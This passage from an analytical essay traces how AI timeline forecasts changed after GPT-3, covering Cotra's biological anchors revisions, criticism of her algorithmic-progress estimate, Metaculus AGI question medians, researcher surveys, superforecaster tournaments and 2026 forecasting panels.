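Her third reason was to give "GPT-N" its own weight as an anchor. This hypothesis says that training TAI takes about as much computation as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain. It allows for some extra training by reward, provided this takes little computation by comparison. The old short-horizon anchor had assumed a typical horizon of 32 seconds, while a language model's is about one second. Dividing the short-horizon median by 32 gives roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or a million times the computation used to train GPT-3. Gwern's extrapolation of the loss had given a similar figure, but the two estimates rest on different guesses, each uncertain by at least an order of magnitude, so their agreement means little.

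The other four reasons mattered less. She expected profitable AI to draw more money into research than her trend lines assumed. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling. AI systems had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

Only two of the seven reasons, the continued scaling and the benchmark results, are mainly about events after 2020. Cotra put most of the change down to further thought and conversation. She also said she could have been biased against a big revision, because it makes a forecaster look worse, or towards shorter timelines, because most of her friends already believed in them. GPT-3 influenced her forecast more in 2022 than it had before, mostly because she had changed her view of what TAI requires.

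The Chinchilla result, by contrast, implied that scaling up would take more data than Cotra had estimated. Cotra had assumed, largely from the work of Kaplan and colleagues, that data needs grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but Chinchilla showed that they should grow in direct proportion. Scaling up 1,700-fold, from GPT-3's size to Cotra's central estimate, takes about 390 times as much data under the old rule and 1,700 times as much under the new one.

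Some readers found it odd that a better training method could delay TAI, since developers could still use the old one. Chinchilla's effect on timelines depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so needing more data increased the compute required to train it. Someone who fixes a target loss instead, as Gwern did, should conclude that reaching it takes less compute. Fixing the loss seems more natural for language models, where developers can choose the size, and it makes Chinchilla a reason for shorter timelines.

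### Tom Brown's other paper

By February 2026 even the revised date looked late to many people. Scott Alexander asked what had gone wrong in the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about scaling and close on spending and hardware prices, and he blamed the late date largely on her figure for algorithmic progress.

That figure came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published in May 2020, the same month as GPT-3. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, meaning the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

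Cotra assumed a slower rate of algorithmic progress, with the compute needed to train a transformative model halving about every two and a half years. She reasoned that researchers had been able to optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test, but could not yet do so for a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once. She admitted that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the forecast.

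Later research suggests that Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the compute savings. Algorithms improved much faster at the frontier.

Alexander took his comparison from a review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, but the measured rate was 3-fold. Effective computation, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of her underestimate.

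The medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, developers would need about 20 years to reach the anchor. At 10.7-fold, they would need about 11. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, because spending cannot keep growing at a constant rate, but it shows that a badly chosen growth rate can move a forecast by about a decade.

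Hernandez and Brown's result explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so Cotra would still have been well short of 3-fold if she had used it unchanged. Their paper also reported faster progress for some language and game-playing systems, which was a hint in 2020 that image classifiers were a poor guide.

Other people had seen the weakness earlier. nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it treated the rates of improvement as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given these rates probability distributions too, early dates would have looked more likely.

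### Was the method sound?

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's post, raised a different objection, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the technology of 2020 lagged behind biology by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, using comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. His objection concerns the forecast's starting point, while Alexander's concerns the rate of progress afterwards, so if Schneider-Joseph is right, correcting the rate alone would not repair the model.

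*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a harsher reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that multiplying rough estimates works well only when each one is roughly right, and that averaging several anchors helps only if the process that produced them is sound. It took the evolution anchor, which is mostly a count of computation by nematode worms, as a sign that the process was unsound. Alexander had answered this kind of worry by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if only the brain-sized, medium-horizon anchor is used. In defending the forecast this way, he conceded that the other anchors had little effect on it.

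They also disagreed about whether progress since GPT-3 had come from the same methods. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that researchers would find new methods long before anyone could afford the amounts of computation Cotra estimated. Alexander thought the scaling that GPT-3 made famous had mostly continued. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* pointed to test-time compute, the extra computation that newer models use to reason before they answer. Cotra's formula counts only training. One commenter defended her on the ground that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so training still matters most. The objection still has some force, because GPT-5 was a much smaller step up in training computation than earlier GPT models had been.

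Alexander also thought the short-horizon anchor was ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, yet are not AGI. But this mixes up two kinds of horizon. The research organisation METR measures how long a task takes a human expert, while Cotra's effective horizon is the wait between training signals. A model could get a signal every second and still learn to finish day-long tasks, a possibility Cotra listed in 2020. Progress on long tasks may even be evidence in favour of short-horizon training.

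Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Cotra thanked in 2022 for discussions of short-horizon training, kept the structure of her model but dropped the biological anchors. According to the LessWrong reply, he used his own estimates of the computation AGI would need.

Cotra now works at METR, and her recent forecasts concern other milestones. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative", because METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thought it more likely than not that AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human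 labour within ten years. She described that as a late milestone, so she presumably expects weaker ones sooner.

Her most recent argument, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), came out on November 6. METR had found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra estimated that AI must be making the company's researchers roughly ten times as productive. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She did not present this as her median, but it relies on the same feedback loop she listed first among her reasons in 2022.

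## How group forecasts moved and how much GPT-3 explains

Irpan and Cotra both explained in writing why they changed their dates, but a group forecast is mostly just a line on a graph, so people have to guess from the timing why it moved. The graph people usually cite for GPT-3 comes from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make one. Metaculus runs two questions about general AI, and the forecasts for them are very different.

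### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. According to the Metaculus question's full text, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90 percent on a hard version of the Winograd test, which checks whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
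- match the 75th percentile of students on SAT maths, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

Developers can't just combine four programs, because the system should also be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020, almost three months after the paper, so it has no forecasts from before GPT-3 to compare with later ones. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a detailed model car, average 90 percent on exam-style questions from many fields, and solve programming problems at the level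 of a job interview.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the question's wording as of March 2026. Some of that wording seems to have been added after the question opened, since it includes exam questions from a dataset published in September 2020 and a "circa-2021" car kit. So the first forecasters were probably answering a somewhat different question.

Neither test closely matches what most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that the stricter question requires too much robotics but no long projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

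Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight when it calculates the median. As a rule of thumb, about √n new predictions can substantially shift the median on a question with n forecasters. The weaker question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, so four or five new predictions could shift its median. At one point in spring 2022 it had 298 forecasters, so about 17 new predictions could do the same.

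| Date | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | opened on the 23rd |
| November 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | 2043, falling to 2036 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| About December 2024 | October 2026 | January 2032 |
| About February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
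| About autumn 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the figures for early 2020 and spring 2023, and the 2057 date. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives the October 2022 figures. The other figures come from saved copies of the question pages, such as Metaculus' pages for the weaker and stricter questions, and from what forecasters wrote at the time.

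### The fall of 2020

The weaker median fell 18 years between early 2020 and August. GPT-3 came out on 28 May, so the timing is consistent with GPT-3 causing the fall. But the dated accounts don't cover the months between early 2020 and August, so they don't show whether the fall began before the release.

The small number of forecasters is a bigger problem. If a few newcomers with early dates joined in June, the median would have dropped even if none of the original forecasters had changed their minds. Those newcomers might have come because of GPT-3, but then the graph would show who had become interested in the question rather than people changing their forecasts.

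GPT-3 was also relevant to only part of the test. It was clearly progress on conversation and pronouns, but it couldn't read an image of an exam page or play an Atari game. A forecaster who brought the date forward by 18 years because of GPT-3 had to believe that the same approach would soon work for those tasks too. Gwern believed something like this, but the median can't be used to tell how many Metaculus users did.

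The median then rose to 2047 by October 2021, regaining 15 of the 18 years it had lost, even though GPT-3 was no less capable than before. One forecaster wondered whether people had lost patience because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. That would be a reasonable response if they had expected a successor quickly, but the lasting change was still only about three years, which is well within this question's ordinary noise.

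Some popular charts show a much larger effect. *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), a report by the investment firm ARK Invest, shows the expected wait for general AI falling from 80 years to 50 around GPT-3. It describes the stricter test, which did not exist before GPT-3. According to a note under the chart, ARK derived some values from forecasts on the weaker question. Metaculus forecasters on that question expected a wait of about 30 years in early 2020, so the 80-year figure is ARK's conversion and not their forecast.

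80,000 Hours also gives a 2020 forecast of 50 years until AGI, but calls the figure a median in the text and a mean in the chart's caption. The two can differ widely. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2190, their median is 2040 and their mean is 2071.

That summer, users of the forum LessWrong also posted their own probability distributions for AGI in *Forecasting Thread* (2020). Their pooled median on 1 September was June 2047, 15 years later than the Metaculus figure from August. Both groups had access to the same paper, but they were probably picturing different achievements.

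One participant recorded a forecast just after reading an article about GPT-3, but relied mainly on a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on any particular model. The rule gives something that has lasted a certain number of years a 50 percent chance of lasting at least that many more. AI research was then 64 years old, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so the rule gave a median wait of another 64 years.

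### The models of 2022, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Most of the fall in AGI forecasts on Metaculus came before ChatGPT, although ChatGPT often gets the credit. In spring 2022, the median forecast for the weaker definition of AGI dropped from 2043 to 2036 within weeks, just after the appearance of DeepMind's Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Here too, new forecasters may account for some of the change, because the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month.

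By 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the weaker median was 2028 and the stricter one 2040. Over the whole year to spring 2023, the weaker median fell by about 17 years and the stricter one by about 26. More than four-fifths of the first fall and about two-thirds of the second therefore came before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else that happened that winter can account for only the remaining two or three years on the weaker question and eight or nine on the stricter one.

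GPT-3 contributed indirectly to these changes in forecasts, because PaLM and ChatGPT were built on the same approach. But forecasters had already had two years to react to GPT-3 itself.

The turning point is hard to explain. In a plot from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 forum thread, forecasts on the stricter question move later throughout 2021, then start moving earlier near December. One commenter found this odd because 2021 had been a good year for scaling and the big releases came only in the following months. Another suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as the cause, but thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month.

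Someone in the thread also fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that, if the trend continued, the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. The stricter question was still open after both dates had passed.

The medians are also not always consistent with each other. Around autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in November 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 36 months later, which would be late 2030. They expected the stricter kind of AGI in June 2033. It is strange to expect superintelligence before an AGI that only has to match people on a few tests, although different people answer each question and medians don't add up exactly.

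Since 2023 the dates have mostly stayed about the same or moved later, even though AI has improved enormously. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared Metaculus with named forecasters who had published at least two dates. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several of them moved later, as did Metaculus. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch pointed out that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now.

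### Did AI researchers move?

Surveys of AI researchers come closer to a before-and-after test. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 738 | 2060 |
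| 2023, after GPT-4 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The median forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3's release, then shifted by 13 years over the following year. In a separate 2019 survey listed by Hadshar, the forecast for a similar milestone was 2060, so the result doesn't depend on using 2016 as the baseline. If GPT-3 changed researchers' minds, the effect was either too small to show up or cancelled out by something else. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

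ChatGPT may have moved researchers' forecasts when GPT-3 had not because more people could use it. A commenter in the 2023 thread thought most people needed to try a system themselves before they could tell real progress from hype, and access to GPT-3 was limited at first. Some researchers may also have expected this kind of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* credits the 2016 respondents with predicting that AI would probably be writing high school history essays in 2023.

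These medians are sensitive to the method of analysis and even more to the wording of the question. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgement calls. When the 2023 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 69 years later, at 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Still, the all-occupations median also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023, which makes it more likely that the shift after ChatGPT was real.

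### The superforecasters of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, two years after GPT-3 was released and before ChatGPT was. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments.

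One question asked when an advanced AI would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, though only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered. Hadshar judged this test easier than the stricter Metaculus question, which had a median of 2040 on the tournament's last day. So the superforecasters' date for the easier test was 20 years later than the Metaculus date for the harder one, although both groups had the same evidence about GPT-3.

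The tournament also asked about some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In a companion post, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into the model and got a median of about 2090 for transformative AI, against Cotra's 2050. (Hadshar's other post gives 2080, but the model's output of 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100 fits 2090 better.) Spending made the most difference. Cotra had spending on the largest training run doubling every 2.5 years from 2025, while the superforecasters' answers implied 8.4 years. They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which developers had passed by 2023.

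The superforecasters had not endorsed Cotra's model, and the 2090 date was not their own forecast. When they were asked directly in a survey after the tournament, their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4 percent. They gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, using a definition that required cheap AI to replace human labour entirely. Yet they had given even odds of advanced AI by 2060. They seem to have thought that an AI could pass all four tests without changing most of the economy.

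### Forecasts in 2026 and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. AGI also counts as having arrived only once most of the panel agrees that it has.

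Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. Their 75 percent date, which also assumes arrival before 2100, was 2065. A rough interpolation puts their 50 percent date without the assumption in the late 2050s.

The panel's advantage over Metaculus is that it lets researchers ask the same people the same question twice. In 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest, and newcomers can't explain them. Nobody has comparable data from before and after May 2020.

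Near-term forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026 the panel expected that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model with that level of success on tasks of just over three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier institute study, which found that both groups had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

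In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. The worst error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

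These errors are some evidence that the AGI dates are too late as well. An AGI date depends on how fast AI improves and on how much improvement AGI requires, and these forecasters have clearly been wrong about the speed. Someone who thought AGI needed 20 more years of progress at the expected pace should shorten that to 10 if progress turns out to be twice as fast.

But the same results can change the estimate of how much is left. Many people would once have assumed that an AI able to solve a Millennium problem could do almost any office job. If it can't, then either the maths was easier for AI than they thought or the office jobs are harder, and part of the gain in speed disappears. Forecasters can also expect progress too early. In spring 2023 the Metaculus crowd expected weak AGI by January 2026, but by autumn 2025 its forecast was almost two years later.

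The benchmark errors matter least for forecasts of transformative AI, which Cotra defined by economic growth. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
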